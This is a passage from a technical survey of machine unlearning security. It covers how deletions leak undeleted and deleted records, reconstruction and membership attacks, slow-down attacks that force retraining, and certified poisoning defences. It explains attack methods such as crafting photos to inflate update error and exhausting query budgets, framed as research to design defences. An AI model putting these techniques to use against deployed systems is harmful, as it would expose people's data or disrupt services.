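The proof by Cohen and colleagues shows that a definition of unlearning can't rule out such leaks if perfect retraining satisfies it. They built the task for this proof, so it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers leak this much.

They also attack k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts records into k groups and publishes each group's average. Suppose the records are 0, 1, 8, 12, 13 and 23, in two groups with averages 3 and 16. The attacker owns the 23 and deletes it. The upper average falls to 12.5, which is closer to 8 than 3 is, so 8 moves to the upper group. The averages settle at 0.5 and 11. The lower group's total has fallen from 3 × 3 = 9 to 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the difference, 8, is the record that moved.

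The attacker can work out the group sizes even though the operator never published them. With six records in total, the only whole-number solution that fits the averages is a lower group of three that lost one member. In simulations with two kinds of data, Cohen and colleagues found that an attacker who keeps deleting points isolates other people's records this way several times. They don't report how much of the dataset this exposes.

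### A definition for the people who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that limits what deletions reveal about undeleted data. Let z₀ be the operator's first output, and let z₁ to zₖ be the outputs after the deletion of records y₁ to yₖ. The method is safe for undeleted data if some simulator, a program that receives only the first output and the deleted values, can imitate the whole series:

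Sim(z₀, y₁, …, yₖ) ≈ (z₀, z₁, …, zₖ).

The sign ≈ means the two sides have nearly the same distribution. This must hold for every dataset and every list of up to k deletions. If a simulator can achieve this, an observer who already has the first output and the deleted values learns nothing more about anyone else from the later outputs.

The exact sum passes this test. Given 96 and the deleted age 31, the simulator subtracts and gets 65. The median fails, because a simulator that receives 40 and the deleted age 60 can't know that the next output is 31 rather than 30. Stronger versions of the definition cover attackers who choose deletions adaptively and who decide along the way whose records to take over. A weaker version gives the simulator one extra piece of information, so the designer must state what the method leaks.

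By design, the definition doesn't limit what the first output reveals. It also doesn't protect deleted records. An operator who published every record at the start would satisfy it, and so would one who ignored every deletion request. It therefore can't replace a definition of unlearning or a privacy limit on the first release.

An operator could meet all three requirements by publishing a noisy sum, at least when requests don't depend on earlier outputs. Suppose every record is between 0 and 1 and the true sum is 50. The operator draws noise of +3 and publishes 53. When someone deletes a record of 0.6, the operator subtracts it and publishes 52.4, which is still 3 too high. The simulator can do the same subtraction, so the later outputs reveal nothing new about the people who stay, and the original noise keeps protecting them.

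If the operator reran the private calculation after each deletion instead of keeping the old noise, each run would draw fresh noise. An attacker could then delete known records one by one, correct each output for the missing records, and average away most of the noise.

But in this example, keeping the same noise to protect undeleted data against averaging breaks the adaptive guarantee that Gupta and colleagues want. A requester who knows the data can work out that the noise is +3 and choose deletions accordingly, just as a requester can exploit SISA's shard assignment.

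An older standard, differential privacy under continual observation, protects deleted records too. It applies the privacy limit to the entire series of outputs. For sums, the classic method is the tree algorithm, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2010. It groups updates into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, adds noise once to each block's total, and builds every output from a few blocks. With about 1,000 updates, each record affects only about ten noisy totals, even though it may affect hundreds of outputs.

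| Method for publishing a sum | Are deleted records private? | Are undeleted records private? | Error after k deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | No | Only as far as the first sum hides them | None |
| Fresh noise each time | Less with every output | Less with every output | Constant |
| One noisy sum, then exact subtraction | No | Yes | Constant |
| Continual observation | Yes | Yes | Grows at least like log k |

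The extra error is small for sums but can be much larger for other tasks. Palak Jain and colleagues proved in 2023 that some problems are easy to solve privately once but not over a changing dataset. Cohen and colleagues adapted CountMod from their work.

A guarantee that applies to each output separately can fail completely after two outputs. In an artificial example, the operator ignores the data and publishes a random string of bits, 1011. When a user deletes the record 0110, the operator flips the bits of the first string wherever the record has a 1, and publishes the result, 1101. Each string is random on its own, but comparing the two reveals the deleted record. If the operator had instead used the record of someone who never requested a deletion, the two strings would have revealed that person's record.

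### Subtracting one trained model from another

Similar subtraction works on some trained models. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, reconstruct a deleted record from a model's parameters before and after full retraining. For linear regression, the attack rests on an identity. Let β⁺ be the parameters with the record and β⁻ the parameters without it. If x is the record's features and y its true value, then

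C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − prediction of the retrained model) × x,

where C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together across the training data. The right-hand side is the deleted record's features multiplied by a single number.

Suppose the model predicts a + bx, and write each record's features as (1, x). Three records have x = −1, 0 and 1, all with the value 0, and a fourth has x = 2 and the value 10. The best fit to all four is a = 1 and b = 3. Without the fourth record, both are 0. The matrix C has rows (4, 2) and (2, 6), so multiplying it by the difference between the two fits, (1, 3), gives (10, 20), or 10 × (1, 2). The first feature is always 1, so the deleted x must have been 2.

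The attacker doesn't have C, but can estimate it from public data with a similar distribution. The scale of the estimate doesn't matter, because the attacker can rescale the answer so that its first entry is 1. With this method, Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly from models that predict income from US census survey data. On CIFAR-10, they recovered recognisable images from simple classifiers with accuracies of about 40% to 50%. An ordinary attack on a single version of their income models did little better than chance at identifying whether a record had been in the training data.

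The attack also applies when a model consists of a fixed feature extractor and a trained linear layer. Gupta and colleagues mention a compromise in which the operator uses deletable data only for a convex final stage, but the published parameters of that stage could still reveal the deleted record.

Bertran and colleagues deleted one record at a time and didn't try to reconstruct undeleted records. On the image site, the Friday batch would mix many records, and for linear regression the left-hand side of the identity would equal a weighted sum of their features. Any one record would be harder to recover from that sum, unless the attacker owns most of the batch and can subtract those records.

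### What two sets of answers reveal

Most users of the image site can see the filter's answers but not its parameters. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can only query a model before and after a deletion, but receives the probability it gives to each class. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the operator trained on it and then deleted it. This is a form of membership inference, the task of detecting whether a known record was in a training set.

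The attacker trains substitute models on similar data, deletes records from them, and uses the results to train a classifier to recognise how a deleted record's probabilities typically change. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a deleted record higher than a record the model never saw; guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and data | AUC with the first version only | AUC with both versions |
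|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The first two models had memorised little that an attacker could detect from one version, but access to a second version made the deleted record easy to detect. These conditions favour an attacker, because each training set had only 5,000 records and the operator deleted just one. In a separate test, deleting ten records at once reduced the attack's AUC against logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842, so deleting records in weekly batches gives some protection. Adding new records in the same update made little further difference.

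In the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, comparing two versions of the model was a weak attack on undeleted records. The AUC was higher than with one version alone but stayed below 0.6, which makes sense because an undeleted record was in the training data for both versions.

More recent attacks do much better on undeleted records. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's confidence in an image's correct label changes after other images are deleted. The model stays confident about images it has memorised, while its confidence in unfamiliar images changes more. The attacker gets 5% of the training data deleted, queries the model from before and after the deletion, and checks whether the change looks more like that of a memorised image or an unfamiliar one.

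Under full retraining, the attack was right 91% to 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% to 86% for a similar attack that used one model version's confidence. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 69% to 70%. Half the test images were undeleted training images and half were new, so random guessing would score 50%.

The CIFAR-10 results may overstate the danger. Retraining a ResNet-18 without 5% of the data reduced its accuracy on new images from 81.3% to 67.1%, but Jasiorski and colleagues found almost no loss from randomly deleting up to 30%. So something besides the missing data probably changed the model, and a large change makes unfamiliar images easier to spot. Accuracy hardly changed on SVHN, so the gain of about 12 percentage points there is better evidence. Every model also classified all of its training images correctly, which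 is a sign of heavy memorisation.

Even on SVHN, the deletion may not account for all of the gain. Two models trained on identical data from different random starts would also differ more in their predictions on unfamiliar images than on memorised ones. If that explains much of the gain, an update that only added photos would expose people in the same way.

In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) sort images into those deleted from the training data, those still in it and those never in it. Their attacker queries the model from before and after the deletions but has no control over them. On Tiny-ImageNet with SISA, the attack sorted 95.6% of images correctly. This result shows that SISA isn't dependable protection, although Chen and colleagues had found that it weakened their own attack.

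Fu and colleagues also ran an older attack on each version of the model separately. It identified 80.27% of undeleted CIFAR-10 images as training images before the deletion and 90.87% after full retraining. On three other image datasets, the rate rose by 6.5 to 11.2 percentage points. These figures count only correct detections, so an attack that called every image a training image would score 100%. The increases show a loss of privacy only to the extent that false alarms didn't rise too.

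### Losing cover when others leave

Deletions can expose the people who stay even to an attacker who sees only the latest model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how easily membership inference detected each image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, which were mostly unusual or mislabeled, and repeated the measurements on the rest.

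Carlini and colleagues set the attack to raise false alarms on only 0.01% of images. Before the removal, it detected 1.5% of all training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After the removal and retraining, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. The people who stayed had become about six times as easy to detect, although most were still safe from this attack. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing the outer layer of exposed records exposes a new one beneath it.

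Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest ones, didn't produce the effect, so a smaller training set can't explain it. A lack of room in the model wasn't the cause either, because the remaining images were still exposed when the removed ones were replaced with 5,000 randomly labeled pictures from another dataset. The paper's explanation is that an unusual image is harder to detect when similar images are also in the training data. For example, a photo of a rare dog breed would stand out more once the other photos of that breed were removed.

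To test this explanation, they identified the 25 images that hid each target best and removed them. The table gives the attack's advantage before and after the removal, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty.

| Targets | Advantage before | Advantage after removing 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images that the original removal exposed most | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 10 random images | 0.34 | 0.42 |
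| 10 of the safest images | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could deliberately choose deletions that expose a particular person. They didn't test such an attack through a real deletion process, and it would be hard to carry out on the image site. The attacker would need to know the training data well enough to identify the 25 images, and would have to get their owners to delete them. Uploading similar photos and then deleting them wouldn't help under full retraining, because the training set would end up unchanged.

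The effect can also occur without an attacker. People who learn that their records are exposed are the most likely to ask for deletion, and deleting each record may expose someone else's. A user's photo that passes a privacy test in January may therefore be exposed by March, even if that user has done nothing.

### A year of Fridays

The attacks on trained models described here use at most two versions, while someone who watches the image site for a year could save more than 50. Chen and colleagues tested their attack on a deleted record when the operator had produced other models between the two the attacker sees. With up to ten unseen models in between, the attack still had an AUC of at least 0.84 for logistic regression, but it weakened as the number of unseen models grew towards 250. Other people's deletions make the target's harder to detect, so an attacker who saves every version should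 do better than one who checks twice a year.

A long series of model versions could turn weak evidence about undeleted records into strong evidence. Chen and colleagues found an AUC of at most about 0.6 for these records from one pair of versions. If 52 pairs each gave independent evidence that strong, with normally distributed scores, combining them would raise the AUC to about 0.97.

Real releases would give less than that, because neighbouring pairs share a model. An unfamiliar photo that every version classifies easily would also look like a training photo every week, and averaging can't correct that repeated error. Under SISA, unchanged shards add no evidence. The calculation therefore overestimates the attacker's success, but it shows that a weak result from two versions doesn't establish that a year of releases is safe.

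## Can an attacker make updates too expensive?

Fast unlearning methods avoid retraining after every deletion, but many are only fast on average. They make a quick approximate update for most requests and retrain from scratch once the accumulated error gets too large. An attacker who makes the error grow faster can force more frequent retraining and undo some of the time saved, even if the model's predictions stay accurate. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a website with traffic.

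### How the error builds up

They attack certified removal, an approximate method for linear models that Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2020. The operator trains a classifier, such as logistic regression, by minimising

Σ [ℓ(θ · x, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²] + b · θ.

Here ℓ is the loss on one photo and λ is the strength of regularisation. The operator draws the numbers in b at random for each training run, with standard deviation σ, and keeps them secret. The last term tilts the loss slightly, which moves its lowest point.

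To delete a photo, the operator takes a Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum is. The estimate would be exact if the loss were a parabola, but the logistic loss isn't one, so the step misses slightly and leaves some slope. A small leftover slope does no harm, because the same parameters would be the exact minimum for a slightly different b, and nobody outside knows b.

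The errors from successive deletions add up. The operator keeps a running upper limit on the total, which rises with each deletion by

c ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖,

where X is the table of the remaining photos' features, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and c measures how fast the curvature of the loss can change. Because Δθ appears twice, a deletion that moves the parameters twice as far adds four times as much. The operator retrains with a fresh b, and resets the total to zero, when it exceeds

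σε / √(2 log(3/(2δ))).

Beyond this threshold, the noise no longer hides the error well enough for the chosen ε and δ. In Marchant and colleagues' main experiments, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, which gives a threshold of about 2.3.

### The slow-down attack

The attacker wants to contribute photos whose deletion will move the parameters as far as possible. They start with ordinary photos, keep their labels, and adjust the pixels step by step to increase ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖, within a limit on how much each photo may change. After the operator trains on everything, the attacker requests the deletion of the altered photos one at a time.

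The attacker can prepare the attack faster by maximising only ‖Δθ‖ and ignoring the altered photos' effect on the first model. This cut the computing time from 39 seconds to 9, but the operator then handled 8.15 requests before the first retraining, compared with 6.96 for the full calculation.

Marchant and colleagues tested logistic regression on MNIST, a smaller set of only MNIST's 3s and 8s, Fashion-MNIST, and HAR, a set of sensor readings of six human activities. The table compares deleting unaltered points with deleting altered ones. The last column comes from longer runs with 500 altered points.

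| Dataset | Altered points | Requests before the first retraining (unaltered, altered) | Share of requests that set off retraining (unaltered, altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 71.6, 18.5 | 1.27%, 4.43% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 20 | 132, 8.15 | 0.66%, 7.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 119, 38.9 | 0.78%, 2.18% |
| HAR | 20 | 42.2, 8.95 | 2.37%, 9.37% |

The shorter attacks barely affected the models' accuracy before the deletions. Marchant and colleagues say that altered points always made up less than 1% of the training set. That is true of the 20 altered images in the dataset of 3s and 8s, but 500 images would be about 4% of that dataset.

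Guo's team reports that full retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as an approximate update. At that ratio, the average request on the two-digit dataset takes as long as about 8 approximate updates without the attack and about 78 with it. Retraining for every request would take as long as about 1,000, so the operator under attack still saves a lot of computation. The attack worked better when the operator used little noise and weak regularisation. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the first altered deletion always triggered retraining, as did 38% of requests over the longer run. But unaltered deletions also triggered retraining 16% of the time at those settings, so the operator was saving less computation even without the attack.

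The attacker doesn't need the operator's data. When Marchant and colleagues made the altered images from a separate set of similar images, the operator handled 7.88 requests before retraining on the two-digit dataset and 19.0 on MNIST, almost the same as when they used the operator's data. The attacker still had to know what kind of model the operator used.

Hiding the changes is harder. The main experiments limited the total change to each image, so an attacker could concentrate it in about 39 of the 784 pixels. When no pixel could change by more than 5% of its range, close to the limit in many of the poisoning attacks described earlier, the number of requests before retraining fell only from 131 to 82. With a 10% limit, it fell to 49.

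The attack has also only worked on models that are quick to retrain, such as logistic regression on small images. This form of certified removal doesn't cover deep networks, where forced retraining would do the most harm. Marchant and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, along with streams in which data keeps arriving. In their experiments, the attacker contributed all the poisoned data before the first training run. On the image site, an attacker could presumably go on uploading new altered photos after every retraining.

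Some newer methods assume this kind of attacker is absent. For example, the error limit in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) holds only if no attacker has used crafted data to distort the similarity measure it relies on.

### Retraining more than one shard

SISA makes no approximation errors, but the amount of computation needed for a deletion also varies. In the version that Gupta and colleagues designed for adaptive requests, a photo is in one shard on average but can be in several, and deleting it requires retraining every model that used it.

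Gupta and colleagues give limits on the number of shards retrained for one request, which hold with probability at least 1 − ξ. If n is the original number of photos and t is the number of updates so far, the limits are

nonadaptive requests: 1 + √(2 log(1/ξ))

adaptive requests: 1 + √(2 log((n + t)/ξ)).

With n + t = 1,000,000 and ξ = 0.01, the two limits are about 4.0 and 7.1. The second is higher because an adaptive requester might find the photo that is in the most shards, so the limit has to hold for all the photos at once.

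The figure of 7.1 is too low to be a worst case, apparently because of a sign error in the proof. With a million photos and 100 shards, a direct calculation shows that about eight photos would each be in at least eight shards. An attacker would gain little by searching for so few photos, especially when the operator adds noise to hide the shard assignment.

A large number of requests is a greater danger. Adding a photo, like deleting one, means retraining one shard on average. If there are 100 shards and the operator handles each request separately, an attacker who uploads 50 photos and then deletes them causes as much work as retraining the whole ensemble. This is an inference from how the method works, as Gupta and colleagues didn't test attacks meant to increase retraining work.

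### Using up the query budget

In the same system, an attacker could force full retraining without changing any data, because every noisy answer uses up some of the privacy budget that protects the shard assignment. If each answer has a privacy loss of ε₀ and the total budget is (ε, δ), the operator can give

ε² / (8ε₀² ln(1/δ))

answers, rounded down, before retraining everything with new shards. With ε = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is 2,261 answers. An attacker with a script could send that many queries in minutes, and each batch would cost the operator a full retraining.

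Gupta and colleagues describe this mechanism as part of their defence, and its use as an attack is an inference. On the image site, ordinary traffic would use up the budget about once a day even without an attacker, because the site receives a few thousand uploads a day and needs a verdict on each.

These answers would also be nearly useless with few shards. In the earlier example, with seven of ten models voting "unsafe", the noisy vote would return "unsafe" only 50.05% of the time at ε₀ = 0.001, compared with 88% at ε₀ = 1. But at ε₀ = 1, a single answer exceeds the whole budget. The operator could limit queries per account or reuse stored answers for repeated photos, but an attacker could get around both with new accounts and slightly different photos. Refusing to answer until the next planned retraining would avoid unplanned retraining, but it would let the attacker shut the filter down.

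### Learning and unlearning from one stream

Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal (2025), in *Online Learning and Unlearning*, study a learner that takes one gradient step on each arriving point and handles deletion requests in between. They measure its accuracy by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight:

regret = Σ fₜ(θₜ) − min Σ fₜ(θ).

Here fₜ(θₜ) is the loss on point t of the model in use at the time, and the minimum is over all fixed parameters θ. If the learner's losses on 1,000 points add up to 120 and the best fixed model's add up to 100, the regret is 20, or 0.02 per point. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of points, so its regret per point shrinks towards zero. After each deletion, Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal instead compare the learner with the best model without the deleted points.

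The "passive" method continues learning as usual and adds random noise once for each deletion. Older points need less noise because their influence fades as the learner updates. In the running-mean example, a point from 300 steps ago has about 5% of its original influence, so hiding it takes about 5% as much noise as hiding a point that has just arrived.

Each deletion costs no more than an ordinary update, so there is nothing for a slow-down attack to set off, but an attacker can try to reduce accuracy instead. For T points and k deletions, ignoring constants, regret is at most

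log T + k² + A if the losses are strongly convex, and

√T + k² + B if they are only convex.

A and B depend on which points people delete and when. If point i arrives at step uᵢ and someone deletes it at step τᵢ, then

B = d k^1.7 √(Σ τᵢ/uᵢ²),

where d is the number of parameters. For a single deletion at step 10,000, B is 100 times as large if the point arrived at step 100 as it is if the point has just arrived. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately delete early points. With strongly convex losses, early points are much less useful to the attacker because their influence fades exponentially. An operator with merely convex losses can protect against any choice of deletions by using a constant step size, but has to know T and k in advance to set it.

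These bounds require smooth losses with bounded gradients. If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, the combined loss must also grow at least quadratically away from its minimum. The analysis also assumes that all the loss functions are fixed before learning starts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses what to add after observing the model.

The k² term is a serious weakness when there are many deletions. An operator could instead discard the model after every deletion and start learning again from the next point. This crude method unlearns perfectly, and its regret is at most about k log T. For a million points, log T is about 14, so beyond about 14 deletions the crude method has the better guarantee, ignoring constants. Both guarantees are upper limits, so the methods might compare differently in practice.

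An "active" version adds less noise but needs more computation. At each deletion, it takes extra gradient steps on the stored data, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of τᵢ. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal compare this with τᵢ steps for retraining. But each extra step uses all the stored data, while each retraining step uses a single point, so the active method may not save computation.

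### Running out of deletions

*Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (Stewart, 2025) proposes the Memory Pair, which treats a deletion as an insertion in reverse. The learner keeps a small, fixed amount of information about the curvature of the loss to choose the direction of each step. To delete a point, it takes a step in the opposite direction and adds noise.

The noise is necessary because a reversed step doesn't fully undo the original. In the earlier example with one parameter w, training on the number 10 moves w halfway there, from 0 to 5. At w = 5 the distance to 10 is only 5, so the reversed step moves w back by half of that, to 2.5 instead of 0.

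For m deletions, the regret is, with high probability, at most

(G²/(λc))(1 + ln T) + m G s √(2 ln(1/δ)),

where G limits the size of the gradients, λ measures how strongly convex the loss is, c is a lower limit on the learner's curvature-based scaling, s is the amount of noise per deletion, and δ is the allowed chance that the noise does more damage than this. The first term comes from learning and the second from deletions. Stewart calls logarithmic regret a first for certified unlearning, although Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal had published a similar bound a few months earlier.

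The number of deletions the model can handle before retraining is its deletion capacity. One limit on it comes from accuracy:

m ≤ (allowed total regret − regret from learning) / (regret added by each deletion).

Suppose the operator allows an average regret of 0.05 over 10,000 points, or 500 in total. If learning accounts for 300 and each deletion adds 2, the remaining 200 allows for 100 deletions.

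The unlearning guarantee sets the other limit. The operator fixes a total privacy budget and divides it equally among the m planned deletions, so a larger m leaves less for each deletion and requires more noise. Planning for four times as many deletions doubles the noise in each and multiplies their total regret by eight. New data can raise the accuracy limit but does not restore the privacy budget. After m deletions, the system refuses further requests or flags the model for retraining.

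An attacker could therefore upload m ordinary photos and then delete them all. The next honest user's deletion request would be refused or force a full retraining. The attacker wouldn't need to craft the photos. This attack is an inference, and Stewart tested the method only on a stream of insertions.

### What it costs to cap the bill

The most direct defense is to make the amount of computation per update independent of the data's content. Exact formulas do this for linear regression and some other simple models, and Marchant and colleagues note that these are immune to their attack. For neural networks, *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes a single gradient step per request, with computation that depends on the size of the request and not the dataset. The method's regret bound grows with √T plus the total change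 in the ideal retrained model over T requests, so an attacker would look for deletions that change the ideal model a lot. Methods that use a fixed amount of computation may also leave more of a deleted photo's influence behind when the photo is hard to remove.

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, reduce the computation needed for updates by storing less of the training data. The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, which covers only attackers who can access nothing beyond what the system has stored.

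Marchant and colleagues' results for the digits 3 and 8 allow a rough comparison of other responses. Suppose an operator receives 100 honest deletion requests a month, and an attacker adds 100 altered ones.

| Reply | Full retrainings a year | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 100 | Computing time for about 92 extra retrainings |
| Weekly batches | At most 52 | Up to a week's delay |
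| Retraining on a monthly schedule only | 12 | Up to a month's delay |
| Regularisation ten times as strong | About 2 | Accuracy falls from 95.4% to 92.6% |

These figures are extrapolations, and the one for regularisation is especially uncertain because retraining was rare at that setting. Without an attacker, the operator would retrain about eight times a year, so a monthly schedule would cost slightly more than necessary.

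Weekly batches limit the number of retrainings but can make each one easier to force. The operator adds up the parameter changes within a batch before calculating the error, which depends on the square of their total. On the two-digit dataset, deleting one altered image used up about 0.25 of the error threshold, which was 2.3. If four such images push the parameters in the same direction, deleting them together uses up about 4² × 0.25 = 4, which is over the threshold. Four altered images a week might therefore be enough to force retraining every Friday, whereas the parameter changes from honest deletions would partly cancel out.

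A per-person limit on deletions works only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Each attacker then gets a fixed number of deletions, as Cianfarani and Cohen assume in their model. A site-wide limit doesn't require identifying anyone, but it makes honest users wait. If the site processes 500 deletions a week and receives 300 honest requests and 400 from an attacker, the queue grows by 200 a week. After ten weeks, a new request waits four weeks to be processed. European law requires erasure without undue delay, so the operator can't let the queue grow indefinitely.

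Scheduled retraining avoids the queue because the operator can remove any number of photos in one run. Companies that only exclude deleted data from future models already do something similar. Deletion requests add almost nothing to their training costs, but the deleted data can keep influencing the public model for months.

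## Which defences still work when the data keeps changing?

Retraining on a schedule keeps an operator's costs predictable, but each new filter still learns from any poison left in the data. The operator can build the filter so that a limited amount of poison can't change its classifications, or try to find and remove the poison.

### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage with an ensemble much like SISA's, in which k models vote, each trained on its own shard. SISA assigns photos to shards at random, but Levine and Feizi calculate the shard from the photo itself, in practice by adding up its pixel values, dividing by k and using the remainder. A photo's shard therefore doesn't depend on the other photos or the order in which they arrive.

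Adding or deleting one photo changes one shard, so it changes at most one of the k votes. At worst, that vote moves from the winning verdict to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the worst possible count after r changes is a − r against b + r. If ties go to the winner, it survives as long as

r ≤ (a − b)/2.

If ties go to the runner-up, a − b − 1 replaces a − b. Suppose 35 of 50 models classify a photo as unsafe and 15 as safe, and the image site treats a tie as unsafe. The lead is 20, so no combination of ten additions and deletions can change the result to safe. Altering a stored photo counts as two changes because it removes one photo and adds another, possibly in a different shard.

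This robustness certificate holds however the attacker made the poisoned points. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, because the models vote on a picture with a trigger as they would on any other picture. But the certificate only guarantees the prediction that clean training data would have produced, so it doesn't help if the trigger would also fool a filter trained on clean data.

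### Why the order of updates stops mattering

Levine and Feizi sort the photos in each shard before training and fix the random seed, so the filter is a fixed function of the current dataset. Two update sequences that end with the same photos produce the same filter. Let Cᵗ be the dataset that the site would have had in round t without the attacker. The actual filter and the clean one agree on a photo whenever

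|Dᵗ ⊖ Cᵗ| ≤ r,

where the left-hand side counts the photos that are in one dataset but not the other.

If an adaptive attacker uploads 1,000 photos, studies the filter after each one, and then deletes 995, the distance from the clean data is five. Watching the filter may help the attacker choose which five to leave, but the certificate already allows for the worst possible five. If the attacker also persuades other users to withdraw photos, those deletions add to the distance.

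The operator can calculate r without knowing Cᵗ. The distance is the same in both directions, so the operator can use the votes of the current, possibly poisoned ensemble. However, the operator has to assume a limit on how many changes the attacker has made.

Suppose an attacker uploads p poison photos and c camouflage photos, then has the camouflage deleted. The dataset differs from the clean one by p + c photos before the deletion and by p photos afterwards, so the deletion brings the dataset closer to the clean one even as it activates the attack. To succeed, the attacker must exceed the certified limit on changes twice. The remaining poison must be enough to change the clean filter's output, and the deletion must be enough to change the camouflaged filter's output. If both filters tolerate ten changes, the attacker needs at least 11 poison photos and 11 camouflage photos, with each group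 spread over at least 11 shards.

Di and colleagues used hundreds of poison samples and hundreds of camouflage samples in their main neural network tests. Levine and Feizi's certificates for similar data cover far fewer changes to the training set. The last column of the table gives the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

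| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

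An ensemble trained on k shards can never tolerate more than k/2 changes, so large certificates need many shards. But more shards leave fewer photos for each model, and on CIFAR-10 the models become too inaccurate for the winning class to build up a lead in the vote. With a certificate of nine, ten poison images might still fail, but the proof no longer rules out their success.

A more complex ensemble may not improve these numbers much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by training several models on each photo. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both versions are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as much as possible from few examples.

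Levine and Feizi get much better results when the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then share features learned from the whole collection of unlabeled images. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the ensemble was 89.02% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. This would suit an operator who distrusts a labelling contractor, but not the image site, where attackers supply the photos themselves.

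More recent work tries to certify training without dividing the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy in one framework. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims to give the first general method for unmodified training that is both sound and complete. A method is sound if it certifies only verdicts that no allowed attack could change, and complete if it certifies all such verdicts. Mixed-integer programming is an exact search technique whose running time can grow very quickly with problem size, so an operator who updates weekly would need to know how long each certificate takes.

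### Where the certificate runs out

The argument about order fails if the operator trains incrementally. Suppose an attacker uploads one photo to each of 11 shards, waits for an update and then deletes all 11 photos. If the operator only erases them from the database, the distance from the clean data returns to zero, but 11 models may still reflect the deleted photos. The operator would have to count every shard that the attacker has touched since the last full retraining. Bose and colleagues' certificates cover incremental training, but only for simple models.

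Attack photos also accumulate. The certificate holds only up to a certain total, so an attacker who adds one photo a week exceeds a limit of ten in the eleventh week. Honest uploads may improve the models and widen the lead, but with 50 shards the tolerance can't rise above 25. Adding shards as the dataset grows would move most photos to different shards and require retraining every model.

Fixed shards remove the weakness that Gupta and colleagues found in SISA. Levine and Feizi's method has no hidden random assignment for a requester to discover, so the updated ensemble always equals the retrained one, however the requester chose the deletions. Such deletions can still do harm, because an attacker who controls enough photos could empty half the shards. The guarantee would still hold, since retraining would leave the same shards empty.

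Anyone can also work out which shard a photo belongs to. Raising one pixel value by 1 moves a photo to the next shard, so an attacker can place 50 photos in 50 different shards and then delete them all in one week, which forces the operator to retrain every model. If the operator assigned photos to shards secretly and at random, the attacker would need about 225 deletions on average to reach all 50. Unlike the attack by Marchant and colleagues, this one doesn't need photos that cause unusually large parameter changes.

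How much this matters depends on how often honest users delete photos. If they delete 300 a week, their requests will almost always touch all 50 shards anyway, so the attacker adds little retraining. With only a few honest deletions a week, the attacker can add much more, which gives the operator more reason to limit requests per person. Mixing a secret key into the calculation would hide the shard assignments, but the filter's answers could gradually reveal them. If retraining from scratch means choosing a new key, the adaptive failure of SISA returns. This trade-off is an inference from the two designs.

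### Limiting an attack by its dates

A certificate that holds only up to a fixed number of poisoned photos is little use against someone who can upload thousands. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attack by time instead. Each photo has a birth date, which is when it first became available for collection. The attacker can choose when to upload a photo but can't backdate it, a reasonable assumption on a site that records upload times itself.

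Take all the photos that the attacker added to the clean dataset or removed from it. If t₁ is their earliest birth date, t₂ their latest, and T the date when data collection ends, then

earliness = T − t₁ + 1

duration = t₂ − t₁ + 1.

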